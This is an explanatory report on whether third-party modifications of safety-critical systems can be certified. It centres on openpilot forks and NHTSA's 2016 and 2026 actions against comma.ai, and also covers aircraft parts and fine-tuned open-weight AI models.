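# Can third-party modifications of safety-critical AI be certified as safe?

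## What it means to certify a modification

Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or a body the regulator recognises, that a defined product meets stated safety requirements. Governments rely on it for products such as cars, aircraft and heart valves, whose failure can kill people who had no way to check them. A certificate covers only the product assessed and the requirements it was assessed against, and does not guarantee that the product will never hurt anyone.

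A third-party modification is a change to a system by someone other than its original maker. For example, some drivers load community-written steering software into their cars, and some developers retrain AI models that another company published. Whether a regulator can certify such a change depends partly on the technical question of whether anyone can test it, and partly on the legal question of whether anyone can be held legally accountable for the result. Both questions depend on what certificates do for unmodified products.

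### Three arrangements

Some products, including cars in the European Union, need an authority's approval before anyone may sell them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national authority certifies a type of vehicle, a process called type approval. The manufacturer submits a folder describing the type, and designated laboratories test vehicles that represent it. The authority keeps the descriptions and test reports until ten years after the approval ends. It must refuse any type that it finds to be a serious safety risk, even if the type meets every written requirement. Once production starts, the authority checks samples at the factory at least every three years, unless a specific rule sets another interval. The manufacturer issues a certificate for each car stating that it matches the approved type.

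Aircraft are certified in a similar way. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate under *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* of the online federal rulebook (eCFR). The applicant submits the design, test reports and computations, and the FAA must find that the design meets the airworthiness rules and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Except in the lightest classes, reliability flight tests must last at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine not previously used in a certificated aircraft.

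The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets stricter requirements for riskier medical devices. The riskiest class, which includes mechanical heart valves, generally needs full approval, for which the maker must supply scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended uses. For a moderate-risk device, such as many catheters, the FDA usually grants "clearance" once the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Clearance is therefore good evidence of safety only if the older device is safe. Makers of most low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, don't need to notify the FDA before selling them.

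American carmakers use self-certification, which means they declare that their own products meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, but according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), it does not certify vehicles or equipment. The law requires manufacturers to take "reasonable care", and each violation can cost up to $27,168. NHTSA checks products afterwards and can require a recall if it finds that a car breaks a standard or has a safety defect.

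The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to notice the problem on the road first. NHTSA's investigations then generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for legislators, *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). That may be tolerable for a brake hose, but driving software can go through several versions in that time.

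Many products are sold without a certificate. The FDA does not approve cosmetics or dietary supplements, and companies can market many supplements without notifying it. Sellers still have a legal duty to make sure these products are safe, and the agency can act against unsafe ones, but no one formally determines that they are safe before they are sold.

In the United States, makers of car equipment must self-certify the thirteen kinds that NHTSA lists as falling under its standards, including tyres, seat belts and warning triangles. Other equipment, such as driver-assistance software, needs no certificate or approval, but its maker must still notify owners and offer a remedy, usually free, if the maker or the agency finds a safety defect.

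### Why a modification is a special case

A certificate covers a specific configuration of a product. For aircraft, this is the "type design", which under the eCFR's Part 21 includes the drawings and specifications that define the product shown to comply, and a list of them. AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, describes an approved type design as "essentially frozen". The eCFR's *Statements about products, parts, appliances and materials* defines an aircraft as "airworthy" if it conforms to its type design and is in a condition for safe operation. The international definition, reproduced in SKYbrary's *Airworthiness*, has the same two conditions. So an aircraft with an unapproved wing fitting might fly well for years and still not be airworthy, because nobody has shown that the altered aircraft meets the requirements.

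Even an obvious improvement to one part can cause problems elsewhere, because parts interact. A stronger brake may upset a stability system that the carmaker tuned for a weaker one, and a bench test of the brake alone would not reveal the problem. European Union law accounts for such interactions. When a component works only in conjunction with other parts of the vehicle, the law restricts its approval accordingly and requires the certificate to state the conditions for fitting it.

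American law treats the same alteration to a car differently depending on who makes it and whether the car has had its first retail sale, as NHTSA explained in a 2002 letter to Adaptive Mobility. A firm that alters a finished car before that sale must determine whether the alteration could invalidate the manufacturer's certification and, if so, certify the car again to the affected standards. A business that modifies the car after the sale need not certify anything, but it may not take the car out of compliance with a standard, even at the owner's request, unless an exemption applies. Owners who modify their own cars face no such federal prohibition. NHTSA only recommends that they avoid changes that would make them less safe and that they check state law.

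The U.S. Code statute *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* lists manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, but not private owners. This gap mattered little for most of the last century because few owners could rebuild a steering system at home. Now an owner can replace the software that steers the car without doing any mechanical work.

### Four questions for any certificate

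Whatever the product, a certificate has to answer the following:

1. Which exact version does it cover?
2. Which property does it show, and under what conditions?
3. Who answers for it?
4. What happens when the product changes or fails?

An aircraft's version is defined by its drawings and part lists. A software version is harder to define because software changes so often, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Miles driven without a crash is a popular measure of automated driving, but the Congressional Research Service says frequent updates make it less reliable because the updated system may perform differently from the one that drove the miles.

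The property being certified needs a definition that a tester can apply. American vehicle standards must be, in NHTSA's words, "stated in objective terms", so that two laboratories can test the same car and agree on whether it passes. Stating the conditions of use is just as important. A device that is safe for its intended use may be dangerous in another, and if the certificate leaves out the conditions, people may assume it covers every use.

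European Union law defines the manufacturer as the person responsible for all aspects of the approval, whether or not that person took part in every stage of design and construction. There must therefore be an approval holder (the person or company that applied for a certificate and answers for what it covers), but the holder need not have built the whole product. In principle, a third party could take on this role for its modification, though a loose group of volunteers may have no member willing to do so.

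Certified products can change or fail, so certification needs procedures that continue after the certificate is issued. A European carmaker must report any change to the particulars on file. The authority can then revise the file without new tests, extend the approval (often after further tests), or require a new application. The eCFR's Part 21 makes a similar distinction for aircraft. Minor changes have no appreciable effect on strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness, and all other changes are major. A change extensive enough to need a substantially complete new investigation requires a new type certificate.

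The holder of an American aircraft certificate must report certain failures, including engine and brake failures, to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. The same duty applies to companies that hold approvals for modifications to, or parts for, somebody else's aircraft. In the European Union, an approval can be withdrawn if production no longer matches the approved type, and it becomes invalid if it is found to be based on falsified test results.

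### A car, an aircraft and an AI model

The first example is a car that runs a fork of openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance software published by comma.ai. Openpilot provides Level 2 assistance on a scale from the standards body SAE International, which runs from 0 (no sustained automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, typically by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

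A fork is a separately maintained, altered copy of an open-source program. Sunnypilot's developers describe it as a fork of openpilot with modified behaviour when the assistance engages, and say it follows comma.ai's safety rules "as accurately as possible". Installing it takes little skill. According to sunnypilot's *URL Method*, the driver resets the device, selects "Custom Software" and types in a web address. The release, staging and development versions have different addresses, so two drivers who both run "sunnypilot" may be running different programs. According to the setup notes for *openpilot*, users of the official release enter its address in the same field.

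NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot in September 2026 after five crashes that killed three people, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026). Some of the crashes may have involved forks, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). But a regulator that wanted to certify a fork would have trouble saying what had to be proved. The Congressional Research Service found that there is no standardised method for evaluating the safety of Level 2 to Level 4 systems, including carmakers' own. In a March 2026 report, the NTSB (2026), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, likewise criticised an overall lack of federal guidelines for partial driving automation.

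The aircraft in the second example has an aftermarket part, one sold for products already in use, from a company that did not build the aircraft. By law, anyone who knows, or should know, that a part is likely to end up on a certificated aircraft may produce it only through one of a set of permitted routes. One way to approve a larger change is with a supplemental type certificate. FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* explains that this certificate covers both the modification and its effect on the original design. The aircraft is a known one both before and after the mechanic fits the part.

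The last example is a fine-tuned open-weight model. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights by running the model on many examples and adjusting each weight slightly so that the outputs improve. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually far less data than the original training used. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on referral letters so that it summarises them in the hospital's house style.

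Like a software fork, the result is an altered copy with its own maintainer. But a programmer can compare two versions of ordinary source code and read what changed. Comparing two sets of weights yields millions or billions of small numerical differences, from which engineers can tell very little about how the model will now behave. Training on the new data may have given the model the house style but also unintentionally weakened its safeguards, the training or filters meant to stop it from giving harmful output. Identifying the version is easy, because a digital fingerprint of the file shows whether two copies are identical. Recalling it is hard, because the developer cannot get the weights back once people have downloaded them.

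### Two meanings of "safe"

Calling a fine-tuned model safe may mean that it is safe in one fixed use. The hospital's summariser runs on the hospital's computers, receives only referral letters, and passes its output to a clinician who has the original letter. An evaluator can measure how often the summary omits an allergy and how often the clinician catches the omission. Regulators already certify products in this sense. The FDA judges a high-risk device for its intended uses, and the FAA judges an aircraft for its category and under stated operating limitations.

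They may also mean that the model is safe for anyone to have. That claim covers everything a stranger could do with the file, including removing the filters, fine-tuning the model again, or asking it for help with a crime. Aircraft certification offers no precedent for this. A type certificate does not cover an aircraft that somebody has since rebuilt without approval, and an aircraft no longer meets the definition of airworthiness once it departs from its approved design.

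A model can be safe for a fixed use without being safe to release to everyone, and the reverse is also true. A small model with no dangerous knowledge may be harmless to publish but still miss a patient's allergy when it summarises a letter. A capable model may summarise letters without error inside the hospital, yet give a criminal real help once someone removes its safeguards. The two kinds of safety also need different evidence. An evaluator can test a fixed use by specifying the version and the conditions, whereas a certificate for release to everyone would have to cover versions that do not exist yet, made by people the evaluator does not know.

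## How American regulators have dealt with openpilot, 2016 to 2026

Driver-assistance software does not need a certificate in the United States, so American regulators have never certified openpilot or refused to certify it. NHTSA has used two other powers. In 2016 it demanded information about comma.ai's first product, and the company cancelled the product rather than answer. In September 2026 it began investigating whether comma.ai's current devices and openpilot have a safety defect.

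### The comma one

George Hotz, a programmer known for hacking the first iPhone, founded comma.ai in 2015. Within months he was showing reporters an Acura to which he had added a camera and computer that could help steer it on the motorway, according to 杜咏芳 (2026), in 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查*.

By October Hotz was ready to sell the comma one, a $999 box that replaced the rear-view mirror in certain Hondas and worked through the car's existing driver-assistance features. He said it would not make a car autonomous and that drivers remained fully responsible. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016), he also said it "should be legal everywhere the Honda systems are", because it was an upgrade to them. But Honda's right to sell its own steering software does not show that someone else's software will work safely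 with the same motor and sensors.

NHTSA wrote to comma.ai on 27 October, a week after Hotz published that argument. It enclosed a special order, a legally binding demand for information, which comma.ai had to answer under oath by 10 November or risk a penalty of up to $21,000 a day. NHTSA also wrote that it would "strongly encourage you to delay selling or deploying your product" until the company could ensure that the product was safe. The agency thought it highly likely that some drivers would use the device beyond its intended purpose.

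NHTSA warned that it could prohibit the sale of the comma one (Fortune, 2016), but it did not ban the device, and the daily penalty applied only to failing to answer its questions. *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) lists them all. Some were simple requests for facts: how an owner installs the device, how a driver uses it, which cars it supports, when it goes on sale and which shops will sell it.

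Other questions were closer to what a certifier would need to know. NHTSA asked under what conditions a car with the comma one could operate safely, including road types, speeds, traffic, weather and what the driver would have to do. It then asked for the tests or analysis behind that answer. It also asked what comma.ai had done to make sure the device had no unintended effects on the rest of the car, and whether anyone had checked that the car would still meet federal safety standards.

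One question was about cars that comma.ai did not support. Tatarevic pointed out that the device was to connect through a standard diagnostic port. An owner could therefore plug it into a model that Hotz had never tried, where its messages on the car's internal network might have had unexpected effects.

Two more questions concerned the rearview mirror, which Federal Standard No. 111 requires. The comma one was mounted in the mirror's place, which the Eno Center for Transportation called the design's fatal flaw.

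None of the fifteen questions covered later versions of the software or changes that other people might make to it. That made sense in 2016, when NHTSA was looking at a finished product from one company.

The day after the letter's date, Hotz announced on Twitter that he was cancelling the comma one. In messages that Robohub reproduced, he wrote that he would "much rather spend [his] life building amazing tech" than deal with regulators and lawyers.

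Commentators disagreed about whether NHTSA had asked too much. Tatarevic thought comma.ai could have answered in a day, and Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety* held that the agency was completely within its rights. The commentary on Robohub partly sided with comma.ai. It argued that Tesla could answer many of the questions but a tiny start-up could not, because Tesla could afford far more testing and its system did not rely purely on machine learning. It also argued that a letter like this would discourage the whole industry.

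The objection has some force, but only against a few of the questions. Any seller can list the cars its product supports. It is much harder to say at what speeds a learned system is safe, because no design document contains the answer and someone has to find it by testing. But if comma.ai could not have given NHTSA that information, it also could not have told its customers when the device was safe to use.

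### Free software and a separate device

About a month after the cancellation, comma.ai published the openpilot code and an early hardware design, as 杜咏芳 recounts. Anyone could build the hardware, now called the "comma neo", from free instructions, according to autoevolution's *George Hotz's Comma One Becomes Comma Neo, Is Available Online for Free*. The company later went back to selling devices.

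Its current model, the comma four, came out in 2025 and also costs $999. Comma.ai says installation takes about 15 minutes. The owner removes a trim panel near the mirror, unplugs the car's forward camera, plugs in a cable made for that car model and fixes the device to the windscreen. 杜咏芳 reports that the company supports more than 300 car models with only a few dozen employees. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, rated an earlier device, the comma two, highly in 2020.

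The main difference from 2016 is that the device and the software are now separate. The *openpilot Documentation* lists them as two of the four things a driver needs, and the driver chooses the software during set-up. Comma.ai would have supplied both with the comma one. It now builds the device, but the software may come from comma.ai or from a volunteer the company has never met.

This separation has not put comma.ai outside NHTSA's authority. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which sets out who must report crashes, a Level 2 system is "motor vehicle equipment". The definition includes any software that is part of such a system and helps control a vehicle, even if the software is free or did not come with the car.

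### Who reports a crash

The current version of the Standing General Order has been in force since June 2025. It applies to named companies, mostly carmakers, suppliers and developers of self-driving vehicles, and Comma.ai is one of them.

A listed company must report a crash if its Level 2 system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone else outside a car. The company must report within five days of learning of the crash, even if it learned of it from a news story or a lawsuit. Failure to report can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Companies don't have to report a Level 2 crash that only damages the cars, even if the cars have to be towed away.

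An equipment maker's duty to report crashes covers any car carrying something it made, so comma.ai has to report a crash even when its device was running a fork. The fork's maintainers have no such duty unless NHTSA lists them, and it did not list FrogPilot, a fork that became important in 2026. Yet the maintainers seem to fit the order's definition of a manufacturer, which includes individuals who develop motor vehicle equipment. As a result, the company that has to report a crash may not know what the fork's maintainers changed.

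Reports also depend on the company finding out about a crash. Ford collected data from its cars, but had not designed its systems to send crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* attributes these findings to the NTSB. If Ford can go a month without learning of a death, a company with a few dozen employees probably can too. Comma.ai's devices upload some driving data by default, according to 杜咏芳, but owners can switch this off.

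The published data may also count some crashes twice, because two companies may report the same crash and NHTSA warns that it cannot always match the reports. Companies can ask the agency to keep the software version confidential. For a Tesla that may not matter much to an outsider, but for a comma device the version may be the only public sign of whose program was running.

### The investigation of September 2026

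NHTSA's defects office opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007 on 21 September 2026. It covers an estimated 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices, as well as openpilot itself. According to Lambert, the office had heard of the crashes from reports under the Standing General Order, a consumer complaint and its own contacts with police.

In all five crashes, a car with a comma device hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured eleven others. NHTSA's early view was that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". The agency plans to examine how the system performs and the "safeguards that are intended to ensure safe operation", according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*.

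The agency also cited comma.ai's advertising, which promised "hands free driving for the car you already have" and said the software can drive for hours without intervention, though comma.ai does tell drivers to stay alert and be ready to take over at once. NHTSA had raised the same problem in 2016, when it expected some drivers to rely on the comma one to do more than it could.

Lambert found four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data. Press accounts describe three of those crashes in some detail.

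The deadliest crash was in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a highway, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. According to police accounts that appear to describe the same crash, the emergency vehicle was an empty, marked police car in the left lane with its warning lights on, while officers dealt with an earlier accident. IT之家 reported that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, and comma.ai told NHTSA that the device appeared to have been running third-party software.

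In the Missouri crash of September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord hit the vehicle ahead at about 82 miles per hour and caused serious injuries. 杜咏芳 reports that Honda, citing the police report and court papers, said the driver had set the cruise control to 80 and fallen asleep.

In July 2026 a 2021 Toyota Corolla with openpilot hit a stopped car near Mona, Utah, at about 56 miles per hour.

Lambert found only one fatal crash in the public data, the one in Louisiana, so the missing fifth report probably concerns the other fatal crash. If the police accounts of the Louisiana crash match NHTSA's report, the other crash killed one person.

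Apart from car detection, the Missouri crash raises questions about driver monitoring. While openpilot is engaged, a camera watches the driver, and the *openpilot Documentation* describes it as alerting "distracted and asleep drivers". If the driver was asleep and openpilot was engaged, investigators need to determine whether the camera detected this, what warnings the device gave, and what it did if the driver did not respond.

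What openpilot could have done depends on the car. In some models it controls both steering and speed, and could slow down if the driver did not respond. In others it only steers and the carmaker's own cruise control handles the speed, so it may only be able to sound a warning or stop steering. Stopping steering at 80 miles per hour with a sleeping driver could be worse than continuing.

The same division of labour makes it hard to say what failed in any of the five crashes. A comma device can be switched on without controlling anything. If openpilot was only steering, the carmaker's cruise control may have failed to slow the car. If the device was running a fork, the fault may lie in code the fork's maintainers wrote or in code they copied unchanged from comma.ai. Investigators would have to settle these points for each crash, and NHTSA has not yet announced a finding on any of them.

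Comma.ai has long acknowledged a weakness of this kind. According to IT之家, the company's website warns that a stationary vehicle in the same lane may affect openpilot's performance. The website also explains that openpilot deliberately limits how hard it brakes and accelerates. This limit is part of openpilot's safety envelope (limits on its outputs that separate code enforces). It protects against sudden hard braking caused by a software fault, but it also means that openpilot can't brake as hard as a driver could for a stopped police car.

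Neither comma.ai nor Hotz, who stepped back from running the company day to day in 2022, had answered TechCrunch's request for comment when IT之家 relayed the TechCrunch report on 27 September. NHTSA can close a preliminary evaluation without action or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage that may lead to a recall. None of the ten investigations NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November was an upgrade of the comma case.

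The outcome of PE26007 will be weak evidence of whether a fork could pass a proper certification test, which no fork has yet been put through. A defect finding would apply to particular software on particular cars, and might not carry over to a fork with different braking logic. Closing the case without a finding would not show that openpilot is safe, since NHTSA might lack the records to establish what each device was running. The case is better evidence of how well a regulator can work without certification. NHTSA started with five crashes and three deaths, and its first task is to find out which program was in each car, which a certificate would have made much easier.

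### Whether the law reaches a fork

NHTSA has three legal powers that could apply to a fork, and they do not all apply to the same people.

NHTSA's widest power is to order "any person" to file reports or answer specific questions, under the same federal law it cites for its crash-reporting order. So it could send a FrogPilot developer a special order much like the one Hotz received, whether or not the developer counts as a manufacturer.

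Regulators can require manufacturers to carry out recalls, and comma.ai is plainly the manufacturer of its devices. For the software, 杜咏芳 suggests that a fork's maintainers may be responsible if the fault is in a feature they added, and that comma.ai may be responsible if it is in the driving model or safety code they kept. That division seems sensible, but it would be hard to apply when a crash results from the two parts working badly together, for instance if a maintainer makes the car follow more closely and comma.ai's model then detects a stopped vehicle too late.

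A recall of a free fork would also be hard to carry out. Comma.ai could fix its own release with an update, but devices running a fork download their software from a different address. They would get the fix only if the fork's maintainers copied it or the owners switched back to comma.ai's release. NHTSA could instead treat the maintainers as manufacturers and order them to provide a remedy. But a volunteer may have no list of users to notify and no money to pay a penalty. Volunteers can also stop maintaining the fork at any time, and the installed copies would then keep running without a fix.

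The remaining power comes from the make-inoperative rule, 49 U.S.C. 30122, which forbids manufacturers and other businesses in the car trade from knowingly disabling a part installed to meet a federal safety standard. The rule does not apply to private owners.

A garage that removed a required mirror to fit the comma one could have broken the rule. An owner who did the same at home could not have, although the car would have been no safer. Owners normally install comma devices themselves, so the rule does not apply to most of the people who put openpilot into cars.

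Comma.ai is a manufacturer, so the rule applies to it. But comma.ai sells the device and the owner plugs it in, and it is not obvious that selling a kit counts as disabling anything. The more basic difficulty for NHTSA is that the rule protects only equipment required by a federal standard, and no such standard requires lane centring or adaptive cruise control, the features openpilot replaces.

Once a federal standard requires automatic emergency braking on new cars, a garage that knowingly fitted a device that switched off the required braking would be breaking the rule, and NHTSA would not first have to prove a defect or wait for a crash. Testers could also use the standard to measure whether a car still brakes as required with openpilot or a fork installed. The rule would still not cover owners who fit the device themselves.

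### Tesla and Ford

Carmakers' own Level 2 systems also go on sale without prior approval. Since 2015, members of Congress have introduced bills to adapt the federal safety standards to automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Cars using these systems have hit stopped vehicles too. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla after eleven crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles, *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* (Krisher, 2021) reports. The cars had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, or its adaptive cruise control. In 2024 the agency began investigating Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, after two fatal crashes on motorways at night. Its first inquiries established that BlueCruise was in use just before both crashes, the Associated Press (2024) reported. *US regulators investigate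 fatal crashes involving Ford’s Blue Cruise hands-free driving technology* (Valdes-Dapena) reports that the investigation covers 130,000 Mustang Mach-E cars.

| System | Opened | Vehicles or devices | Crashes cited at the start | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | August 2021 | 765,000 | 11, at emergency scenes | 1 | Krisher |
| Ford BlueCruise | April 2024 | 130,000 | 2, both fatal | 3 | Associated Press; Valdes-Dapena |
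| Comma devices and openpilot | September 2026 | about 30,000 | 5, into stopped or slow vehicles | 3 | Lambert |

The table's crash counts can't be used to compare the systems' safety, because NHTSA counted different things in each case. The Tesla figure includes only crashes at emergency scenes, the Ford figure only fatal crashes, and the comma figure any crash involving a stopped or slow vehicle in the lane. The periods also differ, and presumably so does the amount of driving. Dividing crashes by vehicles or devices gives one crash for every 6,000 comma devices and one for every 70,000 or so Teslas, but these rates don't establish that openpilot is more than ten times as dangerous. The table does show that NHTSA was willing to open a case on a handful of crashes, whether the system came from a large carmaker or a small start-up.

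NHTSA has used the same legal tools on comma.ai and Tesla. In October 2021 it sent Tesla a special order with a deadline of 1 November and a penalty of up to $22,992 a day (NHTSA, 2021). Comma.ai's treatment in 2016 was therefore not unusual, though a daily fine of that size is a much greater threat to a start-up than to Tesla.

The cases differ more in what a regulator can do once it finds a problem. Tesla writes the software for its cars and can send an update to all of them. It sent one as a recall during the Autopilot investigation, which NHTSA then closed. According to InsideEVs, the agency immediately opened another investigation, covering more than two million cars, to check whether the update had worked. NHTSA could not count on an update even reaching every comma device, because no single company decides what software they all run.

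However, a company that can update every copy of its software may still not fix a fault properly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software because its cars might drive past stopped school buses, and it had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in its original investigation happened after that date, and in November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

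Defect investigations are also slow compared with software development. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The first stage took seventeen months and was meant partly to assess changes Tesla had made to the software in the meantime. At the same pace, the comma case would reach its second stage in February 2028.

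## What engineering tests show about openpilot and its forks

Openpilot's design and the published tests suggest that comma.ai is only partly right when it argues that volunteers can change most of openpilot without making it unsafe. Its argument relies on a small piece of separate code that limits what any version can do to the car. That code can stop a fork from jerking the wheel, but it can't make a fork brake for a stopped car. If the code were enough to keep every fork safe, a regulator could certify it once and leave the forks alone.

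### How the safety envelope works

While openpilot is engaged and controlling both steering and speed, it repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. A camera films the road, and a neural network estimates where the lane goes and how far away the vehicle ahead is.
2. Control software on the device turns those estimates into steering and acceleration commands.
3. The device sends each command to the panda, a small microcontroller that sits between the device and the car's internal network.
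4. Separate code on the panda compares the command with fixed limits and either passes it or blocks it.
5. The car's own steering, engine and brakes carry out whatever gets through.

The panda also tracks whether openpilot may control the car. According to comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, permission begins when the driver turns on cruise control and ends when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake always ends permission immediately, whatever the neural network outputs.

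Comma.ai takes its steering limits from two international standards. Its *Safety* page says they work out at "0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to achieve a 1m lateral deviation". If the software steered as hard as the panda allows, the car would move a metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. An American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a typical car a little over 1.8, so a car that started in the centre of its lane would then have its wheels roughly on the line.

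The panda also caps acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at 3.5 m/s². Openpilot's published code for Toyotas uses the same braking limit, while its code for General Motors cars allows 4 m/s² to leave a margin for downhill slopes. A driver braking hard on a dry road can reach about 8 m/s².

Comma.ai concludes in the blog post that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its control systems working correctly or failing harmlessly. The company therefore invites people to change the driving model, tuning, controls, sensors and even the device, as long as they don't change the panda's code or the driver monitoring. It adds that safety overall is "a holistic thing".

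The argument rests on the premise that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver is supposed to be watching, so if openpilot does nothing, the driver steers or brakes. On this view, software is dangerous only if it acts too violently for the driver to correct or prevents the driver from retaking control.

But that makes the driver's attention part of the safety case, and the panda doesn't enforce attention. Driver monitoring does, using its own neural network on the same device as the driving software. So one of comma.ai's three safety principles, that the driver must always pay attention, depends on the kind of software that the other two were meant to make harmless.

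### Comma.ai's rules for forks

On its *Safety* page, comma.ai prohibits forks from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering, braking and acceleration. A fork that changes any of the safety code can't use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep the full set of safety tests and pass all of them, including new tests for whatever it changed. If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai bans its developers and users from the company's servers.

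Some forks adopt comma.ai's policy. Under sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, a fork that breaks that policy loses access to sunnypilot's channels too. Prohibited changes include relaxing the driver monitoring and letting speed control turn back on by itself when the driver releases the brake.

Sunnypilot's rule about the brake pedal mentions only speed control, whereas comma.ai's blog post says that pressing the pedal ends permission for all commands. A fork that kept steering after the driver braked might satisfy sunnypilot's rule but break comma.ai's.

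The developer of apilot, a fork for Hyundai and Kia cars, tells users that comma.ai has put the fork on a list of unsafe forks, probably because of changes to the driver monitoring and various convenience features. One of those features turns cruise control on when the driver releases the brake, which resembles a change on sunnypilot's forbidden list. Another lets the owner shorten the following distance, which the developer warns in the notes carries a risk of collision. The developer also warns that comma.ai will ban any device that uploads data while running apilot, and that users are responsible for any accident.

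These rules amount to a private certification scheme, and parts of it are quite good. The tests run on the exact code in the fork, so it is clear which version passed. They check specific properties, such as whether the panda blocks a steering command above the limit, and anyone can rerun them.

The scheme is weaker on accountability. The rules don't require an outside body to run the tests, so in practice volunteers certify their own work. Comma.ai provides openpilot "with no warranty of fitness for any purpose", and apilot's developer passes responsibility to the driver, so nobody is accountable in the way an approval holder would be.

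Enforcement is weak too. A ban cuts a device off from comma.ai's servers, but the device can still steer the car. The ban also stops the device from sending driving data, so comma.ai knows less about the forks it distrusts than about the others.

The biggest gap in test coverage is that a fork doesn't have to pass any test of how it drives if it leaves the safety code and driver monitoring untouched. Its maintainers could make it follow the car ahead more closely or brake later and still comply with every rule.

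Comma.ai does more than this for its own releases, testing each one beforehand on a computer, on the real hardware and in cars. According to the openpilot notes that apilot reproduces, it also keeps ten devices in a closet that continuously replay recorded drives. Replay is good for catching software that crashes or gives absurd outputs, but it is a poor test of braking because the vehicle in a recording gets no closer when the new software brakes too late.

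### Dangerous commands inside the limits

The envelope is supposed to leave the driver enough time to correct a wrong command. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues tested this in simulation in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) by corrupting openpilot's commands while keeping them within the envelope. The car entered a hazardous state, such as leaving its lane or getting too close to the vehicle ahead, in 83.4% of 1,440 runs and had an accident in 44.5%. No hazards occurred in the runs without an attack.

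These figures overstate the danger from an ordinary bug, because the simulated attacker picked the worst moments, which a careless fork maintainer wouldn't do on purpose. When Zhou and colleagues chose the timing at random, hazards occurred in 39.8% of runs, though those runs had looser limits on the commands. The simulated driver reacted only to alerts, commands outside the limits and speeding, so it could fail to react as its car steadily accelerated towards the one in front. The simulation also didn't include the panda, which might have blocked some of the commands.

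The steering results are harder to dismiss because attacks that used steering alone caused a hazard after about 1.4 seconds on average, while Zhou and colleagues assumed that a driver needs an average of 2.5 seconds to notice a problem and start to respond. A driver with both hands on the wheel would probably feel the car pull and resist sooner than that, and comma.ai designed openpilot so that a light force on the wheel overrides it. The envelope therefore makes a wrong steering command much less violent, but the driver's chance of correcting it in time depends on whether their hands are on the wheel.

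### Failures to act

The panda can pass or block openpilot's commands, but it can't add one that is missing. If the neural network doesn't detect a stopped lorry, openpilot sends no command to brake, the panda has nothing to block, and every safety test still passes. The crashes that NHTSA is investigating look like this kind of failure.

In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) fed false sensor data to a 2018 version of openpilot in a simulator, imitating faults such as a radar that missed the car ahead or a camera blocked by mud. The conditions for inserting a fault arose in 3,678 of 5,640 runs. In 1,316 of those 3,678 runs, the simulated car got too close to the car ahead, stopped for no reason or left the lane.

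Some of these results are weak evidence about openpilot itself. Comma.ai had not published its vision software at the time, so the team wrote its own lane detector, and the poor results in simulated rain and snow reflect that detector. But the team also skipped the vision stage and gave openpilot's control software wrong lane positions directly, which caused a hazard in 539 of 540 runs. The control software had almost no ability to detect these errors, which matters if a fork swaps in a different driving model.

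When the radar or camera data disappeared altogether, openpilot alerted the driver and stopped operating without first slowing the car. This behavior follows from comma.ai's premise that doing nothing is safe, and is reasonable if the driver takes over within a second or two.

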